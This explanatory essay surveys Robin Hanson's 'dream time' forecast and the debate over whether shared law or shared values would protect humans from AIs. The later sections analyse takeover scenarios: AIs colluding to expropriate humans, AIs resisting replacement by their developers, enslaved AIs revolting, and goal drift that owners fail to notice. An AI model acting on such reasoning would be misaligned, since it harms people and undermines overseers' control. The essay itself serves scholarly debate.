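# Robin Hanson on the "dream time", value drift and accepting descendants unlike us

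## The "dream time": why Hanson thinks our era is an exception

The "dream time" is economist Robin Hanson's name for the present era, a few centuries in which wealth lets people live by false beliefs and by values that do not help them reproduce. Hanson is a professor at George Mason University and the author of *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated human minds. He trained in physics and, according to a profile in The Politic, worked on machine learning and AI for NASA in the early 1990s. He expects the dream time to end and whoever comes after it to want things we would find strange. Much of his later writing on descendants, law and artificial intelligence builds on that expectation, and he was still discussing the dream time in a 2025 interview with The Generalist.

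In this argument, a trait is adaptive if it tends to increase the number of later people or cultures that carry it on, and maladaptive if it tends to reduce that number. Neither term is a judgment about whether the trait is good. Subsistence income is just enough for a being to keep existing and replace itself. An em, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that brain would.

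### Dispersal and the end of growth

Hanson set out the idea in a short blog essay of 28 September 2009, *This is the Dream Time*. The name comes from Aboriginal Australian belief, in which events of the dreamtime fix the values and laws of society. Hanson asks how people in the very distant future will look back on us.

Hanson first argues that our distant descendants will probably spread across space and redesign their minds and bodies. If they are free to choose where to go and what to become, they will split into many local economies and cultures. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he adds a physical reason for this split. If a signal takes a billion years to reach a distant galaxy and return, and musical fashion changes every ten years, the two places can't share a fashion. This is probably the safest of his premises, since it depends on little more than the speed of light, but it applies only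 over distances too large to matter in the next few centuries. Hanson agrees that on Earth, easy communication and travel are still pulling cultures together.

Then growth has to slow. Hanson's example is income that doubles only once a century, which is slow by modern standards. A million years holds 10,000 centuries, so income doubles 10,000 times:

2^10,000 ≈ 10^3010

Hanson rounds this to 10^3000 and compares it with the roughly 10^70 atoms in our galaxy. If one person's income drew on all of those atoms, each atom would have to yield about 10^2940 times that person's entire income today. The argument also works over much less than a million years, since the growth factor passes 10^70 after 233 doublings, a little over 23,000 years.

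At the actual pace of the world economy the wall is closer. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, a companion post from six days earlier, argued that present rates could not last even ten thousand years. The calculation, which Vinding, in *The future of growth*, quotes, takes one doubling every fifteen years and arrives at a factor of 10^200. (In *The Age of Em* Hanson attaches the 10^3000 figure to a million years of growth at the last century's rates. That looks like a slip. With a doubling every fifteen years the factor would be nearer 10^20,000, so the error understates his own case.)

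The argument is weakest where it links atoms to value, because no law of physics determines how much a given arrangement of matter can be worth to somebody. Holden Karnofsky, who developed the same argument on his blog Cold Takes, conceded that it was "never meant to be a mathematical proof". A commenter on his essay *This Can't Go On* reported that nearly everyone finds the limit intuitive, but pointed out that intuition does not establish it. For instance, consciousness might have economies of scale, so that one enormous digital mind gets more value out of each atom than many small ones do.

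In the book, Hanson defends the claim by restricting it to minds with roughly human psychology. Virtual worlds could grow more detailed without limit, but creatures like us would soon stop caring about the extra detail. He grants that someone could build beings who care enormously about refinements that take billions of years to find, but he sees little reason to expect them. This is a little hard to reconcile with his forecast that our descendants will redesign their minds into a vast range of creatures. Still, a gap of 10^2940 per atom leaves a lot of room for error, and the conclusion that growth must eventually slow almost to a stop seems sound.

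### Why income falls back to subsistence

Income per head rises only while output grows faster than population. If output eventually almost stops growing, any steady population growth lowers income per head until beings have barely enough to replace themselves. Hanson notes that nearly all animals have lived at that level, as did nearly all humans until about two centuries ago.

José Luis Ricón objects on his blog Nintil that rich people now have few children. With fertility below two and resources at least constant, he argues, the future holds more abundance per person, not less. Hanson answers that averages mislead here because some groups, such as Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons, grow much faster than the societies around them. If a group starts as one person in a million and doubles relative to everyone else each generation, it will be about as large as the rest of the population after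 twenty generations.

That arithmetic works only if children stay in the group and keep its habits. A sect whose couples have eight children but keep only a fifth of them is shrinking, because each couple leaves 1.6 successors. High fertility can also fade in a group that persists. In three Mennonite communities in Kansas and Nebraska, completed family size fell markedly after 1870, while the Hutterites, who live communally, stayed highly fertile. Hanson's argument therefore requires high fertility to pass reliably from parents to children, by genes or upbringing, for a very long time. Over a million years, only one of many groups has to succeed at this, so the premise is much stronger as a claim about the far future than about any particular century.

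Nick Szabo considered another escape in *Staving off the Cosmic Malthus*, posted on his blog Unenumerated in 2009, four days before Hanson's essay appeared. If culture keeps evolving faster than genes, it might keep overriding what genetic selection favours. Szabo also gave the rebuttals that ideas compete for carriers just as genes do, and that computerised minds may reproduce as fast as culture changes.

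The one large exception Hanson allows is that strong central controls could prevent the return to subsistence. In the book this means a universe-spanning government that regulates reproduction, or many immovable local governments all enforcing similar rules. He thinks partial controls may not help at all, because they become one more condition to adapt to. Limits that vary from place to place favour whoever can get round them, and handing out reproductive rights in proportion to political power favours types who are good at gaining and keeping it.

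Hanson thinks such coordination is far beyond us and will be for a long time. That is fair, but his forecast covers millions of years, and a government might need to establish control only once, before its subjects scatter beyond reach. Hanson allows for this in his essay, where he writes that later people may remember how "history hung by a precarious thread" on a few choices about coordination that could permanently change what was open to them. He also imagines tragedies about people of our time who foresaw the long adaptive ages and tried in vain to stop them. His forecast of a return to subsistence therefore depends on such coordination not happening, and he gives no probability for that.

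### Were earlier societies really adaptive?

Hanson expects selection to adapt behaviour to its surroundings in the far future, when change is slow and our descendants have little to spare. Behaviour that leaves fewer successors will dwindle, and the behaviour that remains will fit its surroundings closely. The far future should resemble the far past in this way. He says our forager ancestors held many false beliefs, but those beliefs rarely did them much harm.

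A reader disputed this in the comments on a 2024 post at Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog. The reader said that the traditions of the Sawi of Papua New Guinea and the Yoruba of southern Nigeria sustained endless rounds of distrust and murder within and between villages, and that people all over the world have killed supposed witches. The reader asked whether such behavior is adaptive and, if so, whether for individuals or for groups.

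Part of this objection misses Hanson's claim, which is about numbers of descendants, not kindness or peace. A feud can ruin two villages, yet any family that disarms first does even worse. He says in the book that adaptive behaviour may hurt life as a whole. But the reader's second question is a good one, because saying that a practice persisted because it was adaptive explains little without saying what it was adaptive for. Hanson offers no measurements for witch-killing or anything like it. He also concedes in the book that farming environments changed faster than genes could follow. That removes some ten thousand years from the period of good genetic fit, so farmers' adaptation would have had to come from cultural selection instead. Our era still differs from the past in degree, but the case for this rests more on the long record of slow growth and low incomes than on evidence about what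 people believed.

### Delusions, and whether small families are one

Hanson thinks later people will be struck most by our "consequential delusions", wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values that affect what happens. The essay offers seven causes. Knowledge has grown so fast that many people hesitate to call anything impossible. Wealth cushions mistakes. People do many things to signal ability or loyalty while sincerely believing they have other reasons. For example, they think they pay doctors to make a relative well, when in Hanson's view they pay largely to show that they care. Humans evolved to signal more in good times, since allies and reputation were among the few investments that lasted until bad times, and the modern era is a very long good time. We also rely more on abstract thought, which he believes evolved more for making a good impression than for making decisions. Modern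 drugs and art are stronger and more constant than anything our forager ancestors had, and professional writers and story-tellers are more persuasive than anyone those ancestors met.

In the book, Hanson adds that American spending on education rose from 2 percent of national output in 1900 to 8 percent, and spending on medicine from 4 percent in 1930 to 18 percent. He thinks a good part of this spending is showing off. The figures alone don't prove this, since people who have enough to eat might sensibly want more schooling and health care.

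Hanson's main evidence is the low birth rate. In farming societies richer people tended to have more children, and now they have fewer. On Hanson's reading of the evidence, smaller families may have produced more grandchildren early in the transition to low birth rates, but today they produce fewer. It is hard to dispute that this is maladaptive by his definition. But it need not be a delusion, because a couple who know all the facts and want two children have made no mistake about the world. Ricón goes further and counts such defiance of biology among our most human moments.

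Hanson later suggested how an actual error might arise. In *We Moderns Are Status-Drunk*, a 2021 post, he proposed that humans evolved to judge their relative rank by their absolute wealth, which worked while most societies were about equally poor. In his account, once everyone grew rich, everyone began to feel like an aristocrat and so to act like one, delaying children to collect accomplishments that might one day raise their position further. If he is right, people do have small families partly because of a false belief about their rank. He supports the idea by showing that it fits many modern trends, including longer lives, less violence and more schooling. But he already knew about those trends, and he reports no test that could distinguish his explanation from rival ones.

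So the word "delusion" covers both false beliefs, which anyone would count as errors, and non-adaptive values, which are only values that will have fewer holders later. Hanson has since said, in the 2024 post at Overcoming Bias, that the issue of delusions distracted him.

### Poor but content

Hanson says in the essay that these subsistence-level descendants will be "basically happy", but he doesn't explain why. *The Age of Em* gives reasons for one kind of descendant, the em. An em needs computer hardware, energy, cooling and some real estate, and competition drives wages down until most ems can barely afford these while working half or more of their waking hours. Yet they live mostly in splendid virtual surroundings, without hunger, cold, illness or physical pain. Most are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs, so they are gifted workaholics who love their work. They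 remember agreeing to the purpose they were copied for. Because nearly everyone is poor, poverty carries little shame. A reviewer at Bayesian Investor (2016) thought most ems were too comfortable to count as objects of charity. A reply there, apparently Hanson's, guessed that a typical em earns about 10 percent above subsistence.

In a 2016 review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why employers would not simply threaten ems with pain. Hanson had argued in the book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it motivates such workers poorly. Caplan answered that they don't use it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear motivated them well enough. This seems right, and it means that Hanson's happy picture of em life depends on ems having some legal power to refuse. Hanson partly acknowledges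 this when he writes that ems dread "mind theft", since a stolen copy could end up destitute or tortured.

Caplan was also unpersuaded by the point that subsistence has been the normal condition of animals and people. He wrote that telling middle-class parents their child will earn what almost every creature in history has earned will make them feel worse. People who live in poverty seem to agree. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that they do not share the romantic view of life on very little. This evidence counts against any cheerful account of historical poverty, but it bears less on ems, whose poverty comes without hunger and disease.

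The forecast also applies only to most descendants. In *What the Future Holds*, on Bet On It, Caplan describes a conversation in which he and Hanson came close to agreement. Biological humans could stay rich if their property rights hold, while the far more numerous machines earn only enough to subsist. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, the economist who expected growing populations to get richer, and Thomas Malthus, who expected them to stay poor.

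Hanson can hold these views without welcoming the outcome. He writes in the book that he mainly tries to foresee "what will be, rather than what should be", and he asks whether the em world would be good or bad only in a late chapter, *Choices*. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, he tells readers who still want to disown their likely descendants after studying them closely that "I cannot confidently say you are wrong." The 2009 essay is somewhat less neutral, because in it Hanson calls our values delusions and their disappearance the return of a "clear-headed" relation to reality.

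### The same forecast as a warning

Scott Alexander opens Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) by saying that Hanson has influenced his thinking more than almost anyone else he has read. But his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) emphasizes what people lose to competition. It uses Moloch, the name of a god of child sacrifice, for any competition that forces everyone to give up something they value and leaves nobody better off. In one of his examples, the first rats to reach an island have food to spare and make art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Rats who drop art to forage then leave more young, and after some generations no rat makes art. Alexander agrees with Hanson that we live in the dream time, and compares it to the brief feast when a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor. He thinks art, philosophy and love flourish now because competition has not yet caught up with us.

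Alexander sees central control as the only hope, whereas Hanson treats it as an exception to his forecast. Alexander wants a superintelligent AI that shares human values to act as a gardener over the whole universe and hold competition down for good. Ricón thinks this view is too gloomy, because people solve such traps all the time through norms, friendship and law. He argues that even the rats could agree to limit consumption and punish cheats, or divide the island into private plots and keep their own families small, as long as they respect one another's rights. Such rules may be enough for a few generations, but over Hanson's timescale they would have to hold against every group that gains by breaking them.

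Hanson and Alexander also disagree about which human traits would survive competition. Alexander fears that emulated minds able to edit themselves would compete until they had removed even their desire for art, and perhaps their consciousness. Hanson's ems fall in love, take pride in their work and stay close to the normal range of human personality. But his book describes only the early em era, which he estimates may last a year or two of calendar time before something stranger follows. The subsistence forecast covers the millions of years after that, and he has given much less reason to think that anyone will be happy then.

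## Shared law or shared values

If our descendants will want things we find strange, anyone who expects to live alongside them has a practical problem. Many people who worry about AI hope to solve it by giving powerful AIs the right values from the start. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a blog post of 10 October 2009, Hanson argued that it matters much more that humans and robots live under a law both accept. By robots he means artificial minds of any kind, including ems.

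### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like. Most wanted robots that were short, stupid, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own. When he asked how they would treat him if he became a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges. At about the same time, he attended a workshop that followed the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. Most of the two dozen experts there could accept robots with high status and vast abilities, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values.

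Hanson asks both groups to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. You would want a country with people you already know, work that uses your skills, cheap goods that you like, and protection from robbery and violence. If you were retiring, you would care less about work but just as much about protection from robbery. You wouldn't look for a nation of sickly, stupid people so that you could outrank them, and you probably wouldn't consult a survey of the inhabitants' values.

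He expects relations with robots to go through similar stages. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, the two trade, and humans gain most from partners who are as capable as possible and settle disputes by law instead of force. Once robots far surpass us, humans have little labour to sell and live on what they own, so they mainly need the robots to respect their property. Hanson thinks that if the robots use the same law to keep peace among themselves, humans could live comfortably for a long time on a small share of a very rich economy, however odd the world the robots make.

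Hanson allows values a minor part in this. A neighbour who loves your favourite hiking trail crowds it, while one who loves your favourite food helps keep it on sale. He also says that newcomers with votes might overturn the law under which you prosper, and that very unhappy ones might revolt. Those last two possibilities matter more than he allows, because they are how the law would fail, and both depend on what the newcomers want.

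### Three reasons to fear foreigners

The philosopher David Chalmers took the opposite view in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that if a powerful AI values scientific progress and is merely neutral about human existence, we can't expect humans to survive in the long run. Hanson replied that April in *Seek Peace, Not Values* and called this "an unhealthy obsession with foreigner values". He asked what people fear from robots that they don't already fear from foreigners, and found three possible answers.

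Hanson thinks the fear of robots comes partly from a fear of strangers, which explains it but doesn't justify it. Our distant ancestors could keep peace only with people they knew, so killing an unexpected stranger was probably the safe choice. Trade, contracts, law and treaties now keep peace among people who look, talk and act differently. These methods require each side to understand and predict the other, but the two sides don't have to want the same things.

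A better reason is that newcomers may outbid you. When cars replaced horses, people who loved working with horses could expect their relative wages to fall. The horses did far worse, since most could not earn their keep. Your absolute wealth matters for most purposes, but a few things, such as houses with a sea view, go to the highest bidder. Shared tastes make this problem worse, since you are more likely to keep your sea view if the rich newcomers prefer mountains.

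Hanson credits the decline of war and theft over recent centuries to better ways of making commitments and monitoring key acts, and thinks empathy for distant people contributed little. He argues that the mere possibility of future theft is a poor reason for genocide today, and that we seem to gain on balance when distant foreigners get rich. Until someone gives a specific reason to fear robots more, he would treat them like other foreigners, cautiously but expecting to gain from trade.

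An invented example shows how the last two fears differ. Suppose humans own 1 percent of an economy that grows 1,000-fold while their share falls to 0.1 percent. Their wealth is then

(0.001 × 1,000) / 0.01 = 100

times what it was. Now suppose the coast has 1,000 plots with a sea view, and all owners, human or robot, spend the same fraction of their wealth on them. Humans used to hold ten plots and now hold one. They have lost nine sea views and become a hundred times richer, which most people would accept. A single expropriation, on the other hand, leaves them with nothing, however large the economy has grown. Even a 1 percent risk of it each year would leave only a 37 percent chance that humans still owned anything after a century.

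The example also treats humanity as one owner. If the number of humans grew a hundredfold, the average person would be no richer. Many people also own almost nothing now. Secure property rights would protect people who have property, but Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, accepts that humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve once robots do all the work.

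Readers of the April post took Hanson to mean that robots' values make no difference. On 6 April he added that they make some difference, and that robots may well be dangerous. He objected that dwelling on how much robots' values differ overall from ours distracts people from more useful worries. As remedies, he proposed that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both, and that they use the same or similar institutions, with as few rules as possible that formally treat the two groups differently.

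### What an outsider can check

Katja Grace, later a founder of the research group AI Impacts, mostly agreed with Hanson about law, but she thought he had misread what the other side wanted. Hanson is right that two people who both want sea views share a value in one sense and compete because of it. But the people he was criticising wanted a different kind of sharing, in which an AI would want *you* to have the sea view. Grace wrote that this would in principle be far better than trade, since you would get much more from a world economy that wanted above all to please you than you can buy from the real one.

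Her own argument for law is that outsiders can check whether it is followed. If you know a much smarter mind's goal, you can predict where it will end up but not how it will get there. That makes it hard to tell from its conduct whether it has the goal its maker describes. People already face this problem with companies. It is hard to find out whether a firm gives its workers the toilet breaks required by law, and nearly impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values. This is why we restrain companies with rules, even though we judge friends by their values. Almost everyone will be an outsider to AI, and without law they would have to trust whoever built the system.

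This seems right but incomplete, because laws don't anticipate every harm. The company in Grace's example, which people pay to make cheap red paint, may foul the river in a way no law yet forbids. Somebody then has to notice, write a new rule and make the company obey it. Grace accepted that values would matter most if the first powerful AI quickly came to dominate everyone, because nobody else could enforce anything. She thought it more likely that the rest of humanity would still have a say.

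### Why the strong might keep a law that protects the weak

In Hanson's retirement stage, robots hold nearly all the power. Chalmers had warned in a footnote to his 2010 paper that an AI much more powerful than us, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

Hanson answered in a journal commentary, *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012). He sees trouble between humans and superintelligent machines as a version of the usual trouble between old and young. Old people already rely on younger and stronger ones to honour their savings. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson summarises his proposal that courts firmly enforce retirement contracts, and also bequests that pay later generations to keep up old loyalties. Once such contracts are deeply entrenched, our descendants should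 hesitate to break them, because one violation might lead to others and endanger everything else that rests on contract. He concedes that this won't work in every scenario, but finds it far easier than Chalmers's ideal of proving that an AI and all its successors will always have benign values.

In the 2016 essay Hanson put the comparison more bluntly: "we rarely kill our retirees and take their stuff". However, workers who protect pensions expect to be old one day, and many retirees are workers' parents, whereas robots will never grow old and become human. Hanson's partial answer is that ems would retire too. Retired ems would live on at slower speeds and face many of the same dangers as humans, so they would have reason to help keep the em world stable.

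Chalmers objected in *The Singularity: A Reply* that humans may have too little to offer to outweigh what AIs could gain by taking another path, and that AIs may see no reason to respect a legal system that humans set up. He added that whether they respect it will depend heavily on their values, so even Hanson's method requires AIs whose values fall within an acceptable range.

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Grace tried to work out how law could hold without kindness. She argues that the simple case for robbery, in which powerful AIs rob humans once the loot is worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever the humans would have produced, applies to one AI facing one person. Where many agents hold power, law amounts to an advance commitment by most of them to side with whoever is attacked. A would-be robber has to recruit a majority in secret, and anyone he approaches may report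 him. If the robbery succeeds, the winners belong to a smaller group with a record of robbing minorities, and many of them could be in the next minority to be robbed.

This works without empathy, but Grace identifies two situations in which it fails. If one agent is stronger than all the others together, it needs no allies to form a majority. And if an obvious line divides society, people can guess, without risky plotting, which side others will take, and they can expect the robbery to stop at that line. Hanson's two remedies help in the second case because they make the line less obvious.

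The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presses this second weakness. Its page *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* observes that people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer is a thief. AIs could likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours. They might not even need to judge one another by past conduct, since they may be able to inspect each other's minds or jointly build a new AI that both trust. The supplement compares human ownership of most of the Earth to a city whose laws let mice own the property and make the big decisions. Nobody can say when that arrangement would end, but few would expect it to last.

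Assadi defends the opposite view in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026 that cites Hanson's 2009 post. Alaska holds about a trillion dollars of property, and the other 49 states could take it by amending the constitution and winning a short war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and that AIs that owned property would refrain from taking human property for the same reason, even if humans did no useful work. Assadi also doubts that AIs could rely on reading each other's minds, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built AI.

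Daniel Filan (2026), who interviewed Assadi on the AI safety podcast AXRP, suggested that AIs could cut out those who produce nothing and spare everyone else. Assadi replied that an AI that is useful today will one day be obsolete but still own its savings, so it should fear a rule that allows the useless to be robbed.

The dispute therefore depends on what lesson AIs would draw from robbing humans. Most of them would have reason to object if they concluded that the useless lose their property, but they could go on trusting one another if they concluded that only humans do. Assadi's historical evidence does not settle which is more likely. The Bolsheviks seized almost all land and factories after 1917, and Assadi reports that industrial output fell by 80 percent, but they robbed almost every owner and did so during a civil war. The removal of the Cherokees from their land is a closer parallel,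 and Assadi rightly says that it made other tribes distrust American offers and led to costly wars. Yet white settlers kept buying and selling land among themselves, because they did not expect to be treated like Cherokees.

Hanson's argument for relying on shared law works best when many AIs of different strengths share power, most of them could become obsolete, and humans and AIs are mixed together in the same firms and contracts. AIs could deny humans the law's protection at little risk to themselves if one AI or a close alliance outweighed the rest, or if all of them saw humans as a separate class whose treatment had no bearing on their own. Assadi agrees that the argument fails for a single dominant AI, and puts the chance of runaway software improvement, which might produce one, at 5 to 10 percent.

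Even a good arrangement is more likely to fail the longer it has to last. In his 2016 exchange with Hanson over *The Age of Em*, Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the risk would be about 40 percent per human year. This is correct if a hundred em generations fit into a year, because 1 − 0.995^100 is about 0.39. The calculation assumes that the risk never falls, although an arrangement that has survived fifty generations is probably sturdier than a new one. But even a risk one-tenth as large would come to about 5 percent a year. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees.

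Humans could also lose everything legally. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidise everyone who already needed it and charge newcomers the market price. Hyperinflation could then wipe out humans' inherited wealth. These AIs would fit Chalmers's description well because they would obey the law and be neutral about whether people exist.

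### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose something close to Hanson's second remedy in their legal paper *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that AIs able to pursue long-term plans should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. At present an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent, and an AI that foresees this has reason to resist. They model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer peace.

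Salib and Goldstein argue that a treaty between humans and AIs against mutual destruction would not help, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. They argue that a bare right not to be shut down would also fail, since humans couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it as AIs grew more capable. Courts can, however, enforce ordinary bargains. Humans might supply computing power in return for a cancer cure, then make further deals, and over time the expected gains from trade would exceed what either side could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still occur even if AIs had the right to make such deals.

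The argument in *AI rights for human safety* suits Hanson's trading stage, but it weakens as humans run out of things to sell. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. One of the paper's authors replied that humans might keep a comparative advantage in some work, so that AIs would gain by leaving it to them even if AIs could do it better. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on. Horses still had a comparative advantage when cars arrived, yet most horses' work was no longer worth the price of their feed. Assadi's version avoids this problem by assuming that humans live entirely off their property.

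Other proposals disagree about how secure an AI's rights should be. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up its trained network) and of the computers it needs to exist, so that a violent takeover would not be worth the risk. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) weighs AI rights against a human right to protection from harm by AI. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests these rights may seldom conflict, because people can take an AI offline for a while without lasting harm. That may be true of a short pause, but an AI that expects humans to switch it off permanently has less to lose by rebelling. An off-switch for AIs alone would also be the kind of separate rule Hanson advised against.

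Filan also asked why anyone would pay to build AIs that keep their own wages. Assadi suggested that developers could take a limited stake in each AI's earnings, or train AIs that willingly hand over their wages. Filan objected that a company able to train such willing AIs could presumably make its AIs do whatever it liked, so property rights would add little safety. Assadi agreed that this would be true if such control could last forever. But Assadi expects the first AIs to be fairly easy to align and their successors to drift away from them as people copy some kinds of AI more than others. Assadi wants property law to be protecting humans by the time that happens.

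## Value drift and the charge that fear of AI is "othering"

The drift that Assadi expects in AIs also happens in people. Value drift is a change over generations, not mainly caused by better reasoning, in what people or their successors want. For example, a society's values drift if its young people stop deferring to their elders because they have moved to the city for work. Giving up slavery because its members heard a good argument against it would change the society's values too, but would not count as drift.

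In a 2018 blog post, Hanson wrote that what happens in any region of the universe depends on what the agents there want, how much power each has, and what nature permits. Past changes in values looked to him like a random walk, so he saw no obvious limit to how far they could go. Most drift happens as new people replace old ones, and he did not see why new humans with new values should be less of a problem than new AIs with new values.

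In a random walk, each step goes in a direction unrelated to the steps before it. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps lead only about ten times as far. A walk along a line, such as one between strict and permissive sexual morals, is certain to return to its start eventually. In three or more dimensions it may never return, and values surely vary in more than three ways.

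Hanson thinks values change for reasons rather than at random. In a 2023 conversation with Grace, which Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, he said that values change because circumstances change which values succeed. Foragers who became farmers acquired farmers' values, and people partly returned to foragers' values as they grew rich. This matches his dream time forecast that our descendants will be well adapted. But selection limits drift as well as driving it, because values that help in almost any circumstances should last. Hanson accepts this and expects values that serve a purpose to survive.

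He and his critics also disagree about how much values have already changed. Grace suggested that core values, such as wanting to experience happiness, have stayed the same while people changed their minds about how to get it. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, told him that most people of the past would accept our values after thinking about them. Hanson listed things they would dislike, including our neglect of their gods, family lines and elders, and said that argument seldom changes values much. Neither side has much evidence about what people of the past would think on reflection, because nobody can ask them.

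### Fifty times faster

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Hanson argued that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future. He started from three premises, none of them about AI. The first is that anthropologists have shown human cultures to be very plastic. The second is that cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change. The third is that those rates will probably rise more than 50-fold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon be unaligned with us, meaning that their values won't lead them to act as we would want. If the change comes soon enough, some of us will still be alive, and our descendants will be the stronger side in any conflict.

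At 50 times today's rate, an adult life of 60 years would see

50 × 60 = 3,000

years' worth of change. That is far more than separates us from 1000 BC, because for most of the time since then change was much slower than it is now.

The forecast of a speed-up rests on only two earlier ones. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says the economy doubled every 250,000 years some 20,000 years ago and every 1,000 years a few centuries ago, and now doubles about every 15 years. Those speed-ups were about 250-fold and 67-fold. Another of 50-fold would not be out of line with them, and would cut the doubling time to 0.3 years, or about sixteen weeks.

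Growth at that pace could not last a lifetime. In sixty years the economy would double 200 times, growing by a factor of about 10^60, which is more than the number of atoms in the solar system. By Hanson's reasoning about atoms and income, the boom would have to end much sooner. But his argument doesn't need the 3,000 years' worth of change that sixty years would bring. Six years at the faster rate would make the economy a million times larger and bring 300 years' worth of change. How far values would move in that time depends on how they drift. If they followed a random walk, changing 50 times as fast would take them only about seven times as far.

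A bigger problem with calling this the default future even without AI is that human children take about twenty years to grow up, and an economy run by their parents could hardly double every sixteen weeks. Hanson told Mowshowitz that he didn't expect change to outrun our ability to adapt. When asked who "we" were, he said whoever dominates the economy. At the speeds he forecasts, that would probably be ems or AIs. So Hanson is comparing AIs with ems more than with ordinary grandchildren, and someone who worries about AI can reply that values would drift much more slowly in a future without artificial minds.

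### How foom differs from ordinary drift

Many of Hanson's readers feared foom, a more specific scenario than value drift, in which one AI improves itself so fast that it soon overpowers everyone else. Hanson thought foom surprisingly close to his default future, with three main differences. In foom, our descendants come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting. Change is also much faster, which he finds implausible. Finally, a single AI takes over instead of the whole world changing together, so obsolete humans are less likely to keep their property.

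He doubts that the first difference can matter much. The third matters a lot, since his case for relying on shared law depends on there being many agents who can restrain one another. A person could welcome nuclear power, genetic engineering and the settlement of space and still fear a lone AI that can kill everyone, so that fear need not be a fear of the future in general.

Hanson puts the chance of foom at much less than 1 percent because it combines several unlikely assumptions. An AI must find a far faster way to improve itself, and the method must keep working across many tasks and through enormous gains. The AI must also become an agent with goals instead of a tool, its goals must change radically, and its owners must fail to notice. If each of these five conditions had an independent 30 percent chance, all five would hold about 0.2 percent of the time. But they are probably not independent.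 If the first has a 30 percent chance and each of the others has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the total is 12 percent. The change in goals may also be unnecessary, because an AI could have bad goals from the start.

Hanson's doubts about sudden jumps fit a view of intelligence as a large collection of small skills. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he suggested that even insects are intelligent largely because they can do many small things robustly in complicated environments. The LessWrong post *contra hanson on ai risk* addresses the objection that an AI's superhuman intelligence can't explain why its owners miss its early growth, since it becomes superhuman only later. The post answers that ordinary ignorance is enough to explain this, because developers don't know what their models can do before training, during it, or for some time afterwards.

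### The fears Hanson grants

Hanson made the charge of othering later that April, in his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* To "other" a group is to single it out for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination. He says people do this when they expect a conflict and think they will do better by refusing to trade or negotiate with the other side. He thinks we do it to AIs partly because some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind, but also because we fear change and know little about what future AIs will be like.

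Hanson accepts that several fears of AI are reasonable. AI might suddenly take most jobs and leave the many people without assets to starve, as he warned in 2016. He recommends insurance that would pay out if this happened, funded by a worldwide portfolio of what AIs need, such as hardware, energy and land. He prefers this to a basic income funded by local taxes because the AI economy may be concentrated in a few places. Where an AI's failures could hurt outsiders more than its makers, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

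He also thinks enslaved AIs might revolt, so he would free any that could plausibly resent their position. This should cost little if AIs, like ems, earn only about subsistence wages. A coalition of AIs and human allies might also seize everything else, and most humans might die. Hanson accepts that this could happen, with or without AI, but he expects the incentives that now protect retirees to prevent it in most cases. He thinks AIs may gradually come to own most wealth and run civilization, an outcome many critics find unacceptable even if AIs earn their position under the rules we now apply to one another.

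Hanson is less worried about propaganda, since teams of advertisers have outmatched individuals for decades and people cope by listening to rival persuaders. He also isn't much worried about misaligned values in an economy with many competing AIs. He argues that the companies that make these AIs and the customers who use them roughly choose the AIs' values and bear most of the harm from mistakes. He thinks the worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners.

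So Hanson accepts that mass starvation and violent dispossession could happen. He disagrees with the people he calls "doomers" mostly about how likely these outcomes are and whether AIs are more likely than humans to cause them, and a charge of prejudice can't settle either question.

### Explaining a fear

In May 2023, after recording more than a dozen conversations about AI risk, Hanson concluded in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that the best single explanation for why people disagree about it was that some "other" AIs more than others do. He had seen an early report of a study in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave 0.38 percent. He had also heard that the study covered four large risks, and that AI was the only one on which long discussion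 failed to narrow the gap.

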